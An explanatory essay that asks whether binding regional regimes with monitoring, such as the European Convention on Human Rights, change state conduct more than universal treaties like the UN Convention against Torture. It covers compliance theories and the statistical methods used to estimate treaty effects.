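# Do binding regional regimes with monitoring change state conduct more than universal treaties?

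## The two kinds of regime and what counts as a change in conduct

International rules on how governments behave take two broad forms. A regional regime is a body of rules limited to the states of one region, with its own institutions. A universal treaty is open to every state, and governments usually negotiate it through the United Nations. The ban on torture exists in both forms. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), better known as the European Convention on Human Rights, forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment in one sentence. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) has 33 articles. It defines torture as severe pain or suffering that officials deliberately inflict, or allow others to inflict, for purposes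 such as getting a confession. It also requires governments to make torture a crime, investigate it, compensate victims and send nobody to a country where they would face torture.

By January 2022 every party to the European Convention had also ratified the UN one. Which of the two does more to change what those governments do? People have argued about this since the European system began. In 1949 Pierre-Henri Teitgen, one of its chief designers, told his colleagues that a commission that could only make recommendations would not be enough, and that Europe needed a court. Governments that want rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face the same choice.

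### What happens after a complaint

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, has one judge for each party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and each judge serves a single nine-year term. The Council's Committee of Ministers consists of representatives of the member governments.

Anyone who claims to be the victim of a breach can apply to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the national courts, within four months of the last decision there. Governments could choose whether to accept such complaints until 1998, when acceptance became compulsory. A single judge can reject a hopeless application, a chamber of seven hears most of the serious ones, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen takes the hardest. Under Article 46 the government must abide by the final judgment,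 which may include compensation. The Committee of Ministers then keeps the case open until it is satisfied that the government has paid any compensation, put right the applicant's own situation and changed any law or practice at fault.

Under the UN procedure, individuals can complain only about governments that have agreed to such complaints, a condition that no longer applies in Strasbourg. According to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026), 176 states had joined the convention by 1 May 2026, and 71 of them had accepted complaints from individuals. The Committee against Torture, ten experts whom the member states elect for four years, gives the government six months to reply, considers the case in private and sends its "views" to both sides. It has found violations in 230 of the 541 complaints it has decided on the merits since 1989.

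The Committee against Torture is one of the UN treaty bodies, the groups of part-time experts who oversee the UN human rights treaties. Their findings on complaints are not legally binding. The treaty's article on complaints doesn't provide for any follow-up after the committee issues its findings, so in 2002 the committee created a follow-up rapporteur. UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations* (2025) lists eight cases from a session in November 2025. The committee closed two of them because Sweden and Finland had granted the complainants asylum. Spain had not carried out the decision against it, and neither had Morocco in one of its three cases. The committee responded by keeping the "follow-up dialogue" open with both countries.

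A rule or ruling is binding if it creates a legal obligation, whether or not anyone can enforce it. The UN convention binds its parties just as the European one does, but it does not oblige them to obey the committee's finding in a particular case. National authorities differ over how much that matters. Ireland's Supreme Court called it "patently unacceptable" that the views of a UN committee might prevail over the decision of a proper court. Swedish law, by contrast, grants a residence permit to anyone whose expulsion an international complaints body has found contrary to Sweden's commitments, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Von Staden's *Institutional Overlap and Comparative Effectiveness*, the closest comparison of the two systems, gives both examples.

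A government that ignores the UN committee can expect the committee's published reports to list it as non-compliant. In Strasbourg, the criticism comes from governments it deals with on other business. Von Staden argues that this makes refusing to comply more damaging, and adds that the public and the press know the court far better than they know the committees. The argument is plausible, but part of the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from interviews about two other UN procedures, in which states seemed to mind criticism from fellow governments more than criticism from experts.

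Besides criticizing a state, the Committee of Ministers can vote by a two-thirds majority to ask the court whether the state has failed to obey a judgment. If the court finds that it has, the case goes back to the ministers, who consider what to do. The Convention does not provide for a fine. The only heavy penalty is expulsion from the Council, but a state that leaves the Council also leaves the Convention, so its future victims cannot apply to the court. The Council expelled Russia in 2022 for invading Ukraine, not for failing to carry out hundreds of judgments.

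The case of Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman and human rights defender in custody since October 2017, shows how far a government can go in defying the European Court of Human Rights. The court ordered his release in December 2019, and in July 2022 it found that Türkiye had failed in its duty to comply with that judgment. On 25 August 2026 the Grand Chamber held that his conviction was to be treated as void and that his life sentence, which no one had power to review, breached Article 3 (European Court of Human Rights, 2026). Three weeks later the Committee of Ministers deplored the detention, asked for information by 14 October and undertook to consider further action by December at the latest (Council of Europe, *Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)*, 2026). Two Istanbul courts have since refused a retrial, and his lawyers have filed a complaint against the judges, according to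 bianet's *Osman Kavala’nın avukatları “Kanun Yararına Bozma” için Adalet Bakanlığı’na başvurdu*. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2026) reports that several rights groups believe the Council has yet to take meaningful action.

Kavala's case is extreme, and the Committee of Ministers calls it unique. The committee closed 949 cases in 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Publication of the Annual Report 2025 of the Committee of Ministers* (2026). But Kavala's case shows the limit of what a binding judgment can do by itself against a government determined not to comply.

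### What the word "regional" bundles together

People who say that regional regimes work better may mean any of several features. The European group is small, with 46 states against 176. Its members are also alike, or were meant to be. In the preamble to the Convention, the founding governments describe themselves as "like-minded", with a common heritage of political traditions and the rule of law. Neither trait depends on geography. Political scientists use the word "club" for a limited group of states chosen by shared interest or standards, and its members can be on different continents.

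Monitoring means regularly checking what states do, through self-reports, peer review, inspection or complaints. The United Nations convention provides for it, as European regimes do. Each party must report every four years, and the committee can open a confidential inquiry into a state if it has good evidence of systematic torture there, unless that state opted out on joining. Under a separate protocol, a subcommittee visits the states that have accepted it. The UN committee often lacks time and money. In May 2026, 25 states were late with their first report, another 40 were late with a later one, and the committee had yet to read 52 finished reports. It had also lost five weeks of meetings in a year because the UN was short of cash.

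Enforcement means material penalties for a breach, such as fines, lost trade or expulsion. The Strasbourg system has less of it than its reputation suggests. The European Union, a union of 27 states with a common market and common law-making institutions, has much more. Its Court of Justice can fine a government that disobeys a ruling. The Union also makes heavy use of conditionality, which means making membership, money or market access depend on meeting stated requirements. Accession means joining an organisation or treaty, and candidates for accession to the Union must first meet conditions in a long process.

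"Regional" can stand for few members, similar members, binding rulings, monitoring, enforcement or conditional rewards, and a regime may have some of these without the others. If we group the first two under membership and most of the rest under monitoring and enforcement, there are four possible combinations, and international rules against torture include an example of each.

| | Weak monitoring and enforcement | Strong monitoring and enforcement |
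|---|---|---|
| **Limited membership** | Arab Charter on Human Rights (2004): bans torture, but has no procedure for individual complaints | European Convention on Human Rights: binding judgments, supervision by other governments, possible expulsion |
| **Open to all states** | UN Convention against Torture: state reports, optional complaints, non-binding views | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court: prosecution of individuals for torture as a war crime or crime against humanity |

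"Strong" is relative, since Turkey kept Osman Kavala in prison after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it must release him. The International Criminal Court is an awkward fit because it punishes individuals rather than states and has no police of its own. Still, the four cells are enough to show a common mistake.

Suppose that governments behave better under the European Convention than under the UN one, by 30 points on some scale. Take the UN convention as the baseline. Let *L* be what limited membership adds to conduct, *S* what strong monitoring and enforcement add, and *I* any extra that appears only when the two come together. The gap between the two conventions is then

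*L* + *S* + *I* = 30.

That equation holds if *L* is 30 and the other terms are zero, in which case courts and inspectors have no effect and the whole benefit comes from choosing the right members. It also holds if *S* is 30 and the other terms are zero, in which case a universal treaty with the same powers would bring the same benefit. More data on these two conventions alone, each with its own members, can't show which explanation is right. Comparing the Arab Charter with the UN convention would isolate *L*, and comparing the Criminal Court with the UN convention would isolate *S*, if nothing else differed. In practice much else does differ. Arab and European governments, for example, differ in many ways besides the charter they signed.

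Von Staden compared how the same group of 21 European states responded to UN committees and to the Strasbourg court, so a difference in membership cannot explain his result. Each state had lost at least one torture case before a UN committee by the end of 2019. He found that the states responded about equally well to both in cases about planned deportations, but better to the court in cases about abuse that had already happened. However, complainants choose where to take their cases, so the court and the committees do not hear the same mix. The court also differs from the committees in several ways at once (professional judges, binding judgments, ministers who follow them up, newspapers that report them), so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

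### Compliance and effect

A harder problem lies in the phrase "behave better". Compliance is the match between conduct and a rule, whatever caused it. Imagine a landlocked country that has never owned a whaling ship and joins a treaty against whaling. It complies fully from the first day and will go on complying for ever, and the treaty has changed nothing. The treaty effect is the difference between what a state did under a regime and what it would have done without it:

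effect = (conduct under the regime) − (conduct the same state would have shown outside it).

Researchers can observe what a state did under a regime, but they have to estimate what it would have done without one. Most disagreements in this field are fundamentally about how to estimate this.

Compliance and effect can rank regimes in opposite orders. If the police of one country would torture 100 detainees a year without a treaty and 60 under it, the country is in flagrant breach, but the treaty spares 40 people a year. If the police of a second country would torture no one either way, its compliance is perfect and its treaty has no effect. A ranking by compliance would still put the second country's treaty first. The same doubt applies to real records. Up to the end of 2019, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Monaco and San Marino had never lost a torture case before the Strasbourg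 court, the Committee against Torture or the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under a broader treaty on civil and political rights. The treaties may have helped to prevent violations in these countries, but nobody can tell from the clean records alone.

A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. A whaling ban has zero depth for a landlocked country. States comply with shallow treaties at high rates because doing so requires little change in their conduct.

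A regime can also falsely appear to influence conduct because the states that join it were already inclined to behave well, which is called a selection effect. Hafner-Burton (2012), in *International Regimes for Human Rights*, reviewed the statistical research and found good reason to worry about this. Peaceful democracies that already protected rights and had little to fear from a prosecutor were among the keenest to join the International Criminal Court. One study in her review found that repressive governments tended to stay out of treaties with extra monitoring, but that a government's human rights record otherwise had no detectable bearing on whether it ratified a treaty. If that holds generally, closely monitored regimes will have better-behaved members even if the monitoring does nothing, which would bias comparisons with other regimes in their favour.

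Hafner-Burton reports that countries in transition to democracy have joined the more demanding regimes faster than settled democracies or dictatorships. A likely motive is to constrain later governments, and for these countries membership itself could change their conduct.

In some cases, compliance is good evidence that a ruling changed what a state did. When the UN committee finds that a deportation would expose someone to torture, the government has usually already decided to deport, so the expulsion order shows what it would have done without the finding. If Sweden then grants asylum, the committee probably changed the outcome, though a Swedish tribunal might have reversed the decision anyway. In cases about past torture, no such document shows what the state would have done without the judgment. A government that pays a victim has complied with that part of the judgment, but the payment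 doesn't show whether its police now hit fewer people.

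## What theories of compliance predict

Nobody can measure a treaty's effect from its compliance record alone, so it helps to have a theory of why governments obey treaties. Scholars of law and politics have four main theories, which make different predictions about whether a small regime with courts and penalties will change state conduct more than a treaty open to all states.

### Breaches as a management problem

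Officials who work with treaties tend to assume that governments mean to keep them. Chayes and Chayes (1993) built a theory on that assumption in *On Compliance*, but admitted that they could not prove it, because nobody knows how to count every time a state complies. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how much weight to give that restraint against the invasions.

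They did think the assumption was reasonable. Governments need not sign treaties that go against their interests, and they often spend years negotiating the ones they sign. Once a rule exists, ministries follow it routinely because reopening the question takes time and staff. An official who wants to break it must first persuade colleagues.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that large social and economic changes take. Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent requires regulating power stations and drivers, which takes scientists, administrators and money.

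If Chayes and Chayes are right, penalties matter little, because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Clearer rules, technical help and open reporting would do more to improve compliance, and a universal treaty can provide all three. A European court might still help by settling what a rule means, rather than through its power to bind states. A vague universal treaty would not count as a failure, since it may be a first step towards addressing a problem more seriously.

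They concede that a government may sign a human rights treaty to please an audience at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying it out. Better drafting and more training will do little about that, which matters a good deal for the two torture conventions. They also note that the members of the International Whaling Convention kept within their quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

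### Why deeper treaties may need penalties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with an analogy about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and at fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

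Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom put years of work into one that they expect to break. High compliance without penalties may therefore show only that the treaties require little change in state conduct.

Downs and his co-authors back this up with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to lower it. Both gain if both keep the bargain, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. The deterrent is a threat to suspend the treaty for some number of periods, *T*. In simplified form, cheating does not pay as long as

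*g* ≤ *v* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

Here *g* is the extra gain from cheating for one period, and *v* is the treaty's value to the country in each period. The discount factor *δ* measures how much a benefit next period is worth today, and Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95. A country that cheats therefore loses about 1.85 times *v* if the treaty is suspended for two periods, and only 19 times *v* if it is suspended for ever. As the agreed cuts get deeper, *g* grows faster than *v*. In their example, a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

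The historical evidence partly fits this argument. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the fall in emissions of ozone-destroying gases came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits them. Where rules got deeper, penalties also got stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, a government could veto a ruling against itself, and members had used formal sanctions only once. When they agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rules allowed retaliation unless every member objected. European governments likewise strengthened their common court as they integrated further.

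This doesn't prove that penalties made the deeper rules possible, since governments keen on integration may have wanted both. Treaties at the end of the Cold War are a possible counterexample, because they cut nuclear arsenals sharply without any provision for enforcement. Downs and his co-authors answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have departed less than they seem to from what would have happened anyway. They also grant that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

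Their claim that some governments cheat on purpose is better supported. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons. Although both countries were able to build smaller ships, the United States built two carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, and Japan broke the rules often and in secret.

The enforcement theory favours regimes with strong penalties wherever states gain by cheating. The theory fits trade better than torture, because a country that loses exports can raise its own tariffs in return, but a government can't usefully answer torture abroad by suspending its own ban. Penalties for torture have to withhold something else that the offending government values, such as money, trade or membership. That gives an organisation like the European Union an advantage over a treaty that deals only with torture, even a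 regional one.

### Pressure from other governments

Governments may also adopt the behaviour of the states they associate with. Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, distinguish coercion, persuasion and acculturation. Coercion changes a government's conduct through rewards or punishments, while persuasion convinces it that the rule is right. Acculturation leads it to pick up the behaviour of a surrounding group, through imitation or pressure to fit in, and can happen without anyone changing their mind. Goodman and Jinks argue that coercion and persuasion face serious obstacles in human rights law, and that legal scholars have neglected acculturation.

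Theories of compliance don't easily yield a single prediction. If criticism hurts most when it comes from governments that a state deals with on other business, as von Staden argues, the regional regime has the advantage. But if governments learn from other members of their group, a regime that admits only good performers excludes those with the most to learn. Goodman and Jinks therefore argue that conditional membership needs rethinking.

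Most of the evidence in Hafner-Burton's review concerns signing treaties rather than state conduct. Several studies found that governments were more likely to ratify human rights treaties if their neighbours had done so. The political scientist Beth Simmons found this for the treaties on torture, children's rights and civil and political rights, but not for those on women's rights or racial discrimination. She interpreted it as camouflage, with governments joining to avoid standing out. If she is right, social pressure can get governments to join a treaty without changing how their police behave.

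### What a treaty gives people at home

Simmons's own theory, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), is that treaties change state conduct through domestic politics, without requiring action by other states. Ratifying a treaty can put a neglected issue before parliament. It also gives lawyers a rule to cite in national courts and gives campaigners and voters a public promise to hold the government to.

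A treaty's effect should vary with the kind of country. People in a settled democracy need the treaty less because they already have most of the rights in it. People under a harsh dictatorship have strong reasons to use it but lack the independent courts and free press they would need to do so. Simmons therefore expects the largest effects in countries between these extremes, and reports finding this pattern in her data.

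If treaties work this way, a universal treaty without penalties could change state conduct as much as a regional one, provided that national judges apply it. Even an insincere signature might have some effect. Hafner-Burton describes research arguing that governments that join for show may later regret it where citizens' groups are strong enough to make them keep their commitments.

*Explaining International Human Rights Regimes* (Moravcsik, 1995) accounts for Europe's success in a similar way but gives regional institutions a larger role. He argues that individual complaints and an international court work by shaming governments in front of their own citizens and by drawing national judges and lawmakers into the system. He attributes little of the success to foreign sanctions. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had wide legal powers to impose them, but its members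 seldom agreed to do so. Their 1986 trade sanctions on South Africa covered only 3.5 per cent of that country's exports to Europe.

Moravcsik concludes that the European system improves democracies but does not transform dictatorships, and that it took several generations to work well even in western Europe. The Kavala case, in which Istanbul courts refused a retrial despite the Strasbourg ruling, is at least consistent with this.

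Moravcsik also helped develop an explanation of why new democracies bind themselves more readily than old ones. In Hafner-Burton's summary, a government that has just replaced a dictatorship worries about who will come to power next. Accepting an outside court makes it harder for its successors to return to repression, and shows voters and foreign governments that the government is serious. A settled democracy would gain less from giving up the same freedom of action because its own institutions already protect rights, and a dictator would be constraining himself.

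For reformers who want to bind later governments, a regional court works better than a committee whose findings governments can ignore. But the court's effect is harder to detect if these reformers are the ones who join, because they would probably have improved human rights anyway. Progress in the first few years is therefore weak evidence that the regime changed state conduct. A better test is how a later government behaves when it is less friendly to human rights but still subject to the court.

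### Depth against participation

The usual objection to a universal treaty with deep obligations and strong penalties is that the governments with most to change would stay out, or would join only after watering it down. Downs and his co-authors suggest limiting membership to states that will seldom need to break the rules. Those states can then set a higher standard and enforce it, and the gain may outweigh the loss of the others. They write that "we do not know" whether governments really must choose between depth and breadth.

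In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested part of this. They recorded whether each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols had certain features and counted the states that had ratified it by 2006, allowing for its age and subject.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
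| Monitoring | 6% more (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | 6% more (not statistically significant) |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Financial or technical help for all members | 79% more |
| Financial or technical help for developing countries | 648% more |

Governments apparently object to precise targets but not to monitoring or penalties. The results for financial and technical help fit Chayes and Chayes's view that many states needed help more than threats, though a state that ratifies a treaty to get money will not necessarily obey it.

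The finding on enforcement is weaker than it looks because Bernauer and his co-authors recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement provision. They counted the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, as having one because it relied on a body that oversees implementation. They accept that many of these provisions may be nominal, and governments have no reason to avoid a treaty over a penalty they never expect to face. The sample also leaves out treaties that negotiators abandoned because nobody would accept the terms, so the study probably understates how much strict terms deter states from joining. In human rights, the study in Hafner-Burton's review suggests the opposite, since it found that repressive governments avoided extra monitoring.

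The trade-off may be avoidable. Bernauer and his co-authors cite a formal model by Michael Gilligan (2004) in which it arises only if all members must adopt the same policy. The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets only for listed countries, so most of the others could join without promising a specific cut. In the data used by Bernauer and his co-authors, the protocol had 109 ratifications, while their statistical model predicted 64. They attribute the gap to the treaty's unusual popularity, but its unequal obligations may be part of the reason.

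### When a small group does more

Suppose that ten states produce all the world's emissions of some pollutant. Four of them would form a club and cut 30 units each, for a total of 120. A universal treaty would include all ten, but the reluctant states would bargain the cut down to 5 units each, for a total of 50. The club would therefore reduce emissions by more than twice as much as the treaty.

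Now suppose that some factories respond by moving to the six states outside the club. Economists call this leakage. If 60 per cent of the club's cut reappears elsewhere, its net gain is

4 × 30 × (1 − 0.6) = 48,

which is slightly less than the universal treaty achieves. The two break even when leakage is about 58 per cent. The universal treaty has no leakage because there is nowhere outside it to move to.

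Leakage varies greatly by field. A regional ban on torture loses little by being regional, because ending torture in one country does not lead police in another to start. Regional rules on factories, ships or bank deposits can lose more, because these can move to countries outside the regime.

The comparison depends on how much each agreement cuts emissions beyond what states would have done anyway. If the ten states were each going to cut 5 units without a treaty, the universal treaty achieves nothing, and the club does more even with 60 per cent leakage, as long as its members would not have made their cuts without it. The comparison also depends on whether the big polluters are in the club. If the four willing states emit only 10 units each, they can cut at most 40 units in total. The shallow universal treaty would then do more even if the club had no leakage, provided that the other six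 states made up the rest of its 50 units.

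## How the effect of joining a regime is estimated

Researchers estimate what members of a club or treaty would have done outside it by comparing them with other countries or with their own earlier conduct. The estimate depends heavily on which comparison they choose.

Human rights researchers often score governments from 0 to 8 by adding up marks of 0 to 2 for torture, extrajudicial killing, political imprisonment and disappearances. On this scale, which Hug and Wegmann (2013) use in *Complying with human rights*, 8 means full respect for these rights. Suppose that some countries join a treaty and others don't, with these average scores:

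| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Non-joiners | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Gap | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Someone who looks only at the final scores finds the joiners 3 points ahead, but they were already 2 points ahead before they joined. Someone who looks only at the joiners finds a rise of 2 points, although the countries that stayed out rose by 1 as well. Difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts one change from the other, gives

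(7 − 5) − (4 − 3) = 1.

This is the true effect only if the joiners would have gained as much as the non-joiners without the treaty, which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption. If the joiners rose from 3 to 5 in the previous period and the non-joiners from 2 to 3, the joiners were already gaining one point more per period. Had that difference continued without the treaty, the joiners would still have reached 7, so the treaty's effect would be zero.

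### Controls, fixed effects and matching

A regression with control variables estimates how much better members behave than non-members with the same income, population, level of democracy and so on. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, set out the difficulty in two equations, which in simplified form are

joining = *bX* + *u*

conduct = *cX* + *αJ* + *v*.

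Here *X* stands for a country's measured traits, *b* and *c* are their weights, *J* is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and *α* is the effect of membership. The terms *u* and *v* contain everything unmeasured. The regression estimates *α* correctly only if *u* and *v* are unrelated, and in practice they seldom are. For example, a new government that is serious about reform may sign the treaty and also stop its police from beating prisoners. The estimate of *α* would then include the drop in beatings, even though the government's commitment to reform caused it.

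Country fixed effects deal with part of this by comparing each country with itself over time, so a legal tradition or colonial past that never changes cannot distort the result. Researchers usually add year effects, which remove whatever happened to all countries at once. But neither correction removes the effect of the new government in the example, because it is a change over time in one country. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, accept that the assumption behind country fixed effects is unlikely to hold strictly.

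They add that countries almost never leave a human rights treaty, so their years of membership come after their years outside it. If human rights improve gradually for some other reason, such as economic growth, members will look better than non-members because researchers observe them later. Year effects solve this only if every country improves at the same pace. A researcher can instead give each country its own straight trend line, which in the invented example would correctly reduce the estimated effect to zero. But real trends can curve, and a straight line can also absorb the effect of a treaty that works slowly.

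Chilton and Posner ran 35 regressions, testing seven pairings of a UN treaty with a measure of rights under five ways of controlling for trends. Only five showed a statistically significant improvement. They then reran each of those five 1,000 times with random ratification dates. In four of them, the effect estimated with the real dates was not unusually large compared with those estimated with the random dates.

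Researchers use matching to make the comparison more like an experiment. For each joiner, they look for a non-joiner with similar measured traits, discard countries that have no good partner, and compare the rest. They often pair countries by propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a country with given traits would join. This way, they don't have to guess whether the effect of income on conduct, for example, follows a straight line or a curve. Matching doesn't balance unmeasured traits.

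*Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from American elections. Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran an experiment on whether phone calls persuade people to vote. They later used matching to compare people on the call list whom nobody had called with similar people who were never on the list. Being on a list cannot affect someone who never hears about it, yet turnout in the matched groups differed by 5.6 per cent. Presumably people who are hard to reach by phone are also less likely to vote.

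### Selection models and instruments

Selection models try to estimate the influence of unmeasured causes. They fit the equations for joining and conduct together and estimate the correlation between *u* and *v*, the unmeasured causes in each equation. If countries that join more readily than their measured traits predict also behave better than those traits predict, the model attributes some of the members' good conduct to selection. Researchers must assume a shape for the joint distribution of the unmeasured causes, usually a two-dimensional bell curve, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is wrong.

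Such models are more reliable with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a country joins but is otherwise unrelated to its conduct. A lottery for places in the treaty would be ideal, but without one, good instruments are hard to find. Distance from Brussels helps predict who joins the European Union, but it also affects trade, migration and income, any of which may influence how a government treats people. Chaudoin and his co-authors think that good instruments for treaty membership are very unlikely to exist, because largely the same people decide whether to join and whether to comply. Hug and Wegmann note that a 2005 study of human rights treaties by Todd Landman used instruments without reporting how good they were.

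### Does an IMF promise constrain states or screen them?

The choice of method was central to a dispute about the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which includes nearly all the world's states and lends to governments in financial difficulty. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, a government can promise not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions such as imports, and it cannot formally withdraw that promise. The IMF does not directly reward governments for making the promise or punish them for not making it. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had made the promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than those that had not.

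Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used Simmons's data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to examine when governments changed their behaviour. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 per cent in the last few years before signing. After she allowed for economic conditions, countries within four years of signing behaved no differently from those that had already signed. The IMF generally pressed governments to lift restrictions before signing, which helps explain this pattern.

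Using a selection model, she estimated that signing had an effect of 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost none after that. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect estimated by a standard model. In her view, Article VIII mainly works as a screen. She argued that joining takes so much effort that governments likely to break the commitment don't sign, so investors can trust those that do.

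Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen out insincere governments and constrain those that join. If breaking a promise would hurt a government, insincere governments will avoid making it, and sincere ones will have an extra reason to keep it when foreign currency runs short. They also argued that reforms before signing may be an effect of the treaty, because a government that plans to sign has reason to prepare.

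Von Stein had already given reasons to doubt that possibility. Governments that reformed early to build a good name would probably not relax after signing, yet restrictions were more common in later years than in the year of signing. Countries that eventually signed had also restricted payments less than other countries long before they signed, when they were probably not thinking about the treaty. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't rule out some preparation. A government that had to lift its restrictions to sign might do so and later reimpose them under pressure.

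The statistical part of the reply is more damaging. One variable in von Stein's model marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted membership perfectly in those years. Standard methods have no valid solution in that case, and Simmons and Hopkins rejected her estimates for that reason alone. They also reran her model assuming there was no unmeasured selection. If selection explained most of her disagreement with Simmons, the estimated effect should have risen back towards 27 points. In the second year after a country's last restriction, it rose only from 12.9 to 16.4. Most of the disagreement came from other choices, especially how each model allowed for the passage of time.

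Simmons and Hopkins then tried to match 66 countries that signed with similar cases among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not signed. Most of these periods were useless for comparison, because the average probability of signing was about 43 per cent for the signers and 2 per cent for the candidates. To capture political will, they included openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade regime and democracy in the matching. In the year after signing, the matched signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

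That interval contains both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Between 19 and 24 of the 66 signers had no suitable partner, so the estimate does not cover them.

Braumoeller and his co-authors returned to the same question with a selection model that doesn't assume the unmeasured causes are normally distributed. They tried many distributions and kept the one that fitted best. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points for countries that had signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for those that had not. They interpreted this difference as screening, because the non-signers would have had to change more. They also found that the effect on signers lasted about ten years, and concluded that both sides had been right.

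Their result makes a modest, lasting effect plausible. It gives less support to any exact figure for selection, since their average estimate of the correlation between the unmeasured causes is close to zero, with a range from −0.46 to 0.64. Simmons and Hopkins calculated separate effects from von Stein's model for countries with recent restrictions and found a larger effect for signers than for non-signers, which is the opposite ranking. For anyone who wants to extend a regime, its effect on present members may be a poor guide to its effect on the countries still outside.

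All sides estimated the effect of signing, which is narrower than the effect of the regime. If the IMF persuaded governments to lift restrictions before they signed, it changed their conduct even if signing had no further effect. Von Stein similarly sees the IMF's central role as promoting the conditions that lead states to sign and comply.

### Effects that should not exist

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks tested the usual methods on outcomes that they expected membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor to have little or no effect on. They took 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of subjects unrelated to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, and added a variable for membership to each. About 10 per cent of the results should have been statistically significant by chance, but 34 per cent were. One model implied that joining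 raised life expectancy by about 2 per cent.

The standard remedies helped little. The rate was 29 per cent with country fixed effects and 31 per cent with matching. Separate trend lines for each country gave the lowest rate, 17 per cent, but adding country fixed effects to these raised it to 20 per cent. Removing one source of bias can expose another that it had been offsetting.

Trade rules might conceivably affect literacy or torture indirectly, so a repeat test used a convention on trade in endangered species. The convention's effect was still statistically significant in 27 per cent of the original models. These percentages are rough because the 94 models come from only 16 studies, but the error rate is clearly far above what the published significance tests imply.

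One recommended check is to work out how strong the unmeasured causes would have to be, compared with the measured ones, to produce the whole estimated effect. The finding is fairly safe if they would have to influence joining three times as strongly as income, democracy and the other important causes combined, but not if a tenth as strongly would be enough. The check is only as good as the list of measured causes, because the required strength will easily look small beside a long list of strong causes and implausibly large beside a list of trivial ones.

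### Countries that join at different times

Countries usually join a treaty in different years. Most researchers have handled these staggered dates with a regression that includes country and year effects, known as two-way fixed effects. A survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), found such regressions in 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

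The method can fail if a treaty's effect grows over time. Suppose two countries would both have kept a score of 3 without a treaty, and that joining raises a country's score by 1 point at first and by 4 points from the next period on.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (joins in period 2) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Country B (joins in period 3) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With these data, the regression averages two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, A joins and gains 1 point while B gains nothing, which gives an effect of 1. Between periods 2 and 3, B joins and gains 1 point, but the regression now uses A as the comparison. A gains 3 points in that time because the effect of its membership is growing, so the second comparison gives an effect of −2. The average is −0.5, a negative estimate for a treaty that helped both countries.

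De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, showed that this is a general problem. The regression produces a weighted sum of the effects in each country and period, and some of the weights may be negative. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) explains that negative weights are not a problem if the effect is the same in every country and period, but few people would expect that of a human rights treaty.

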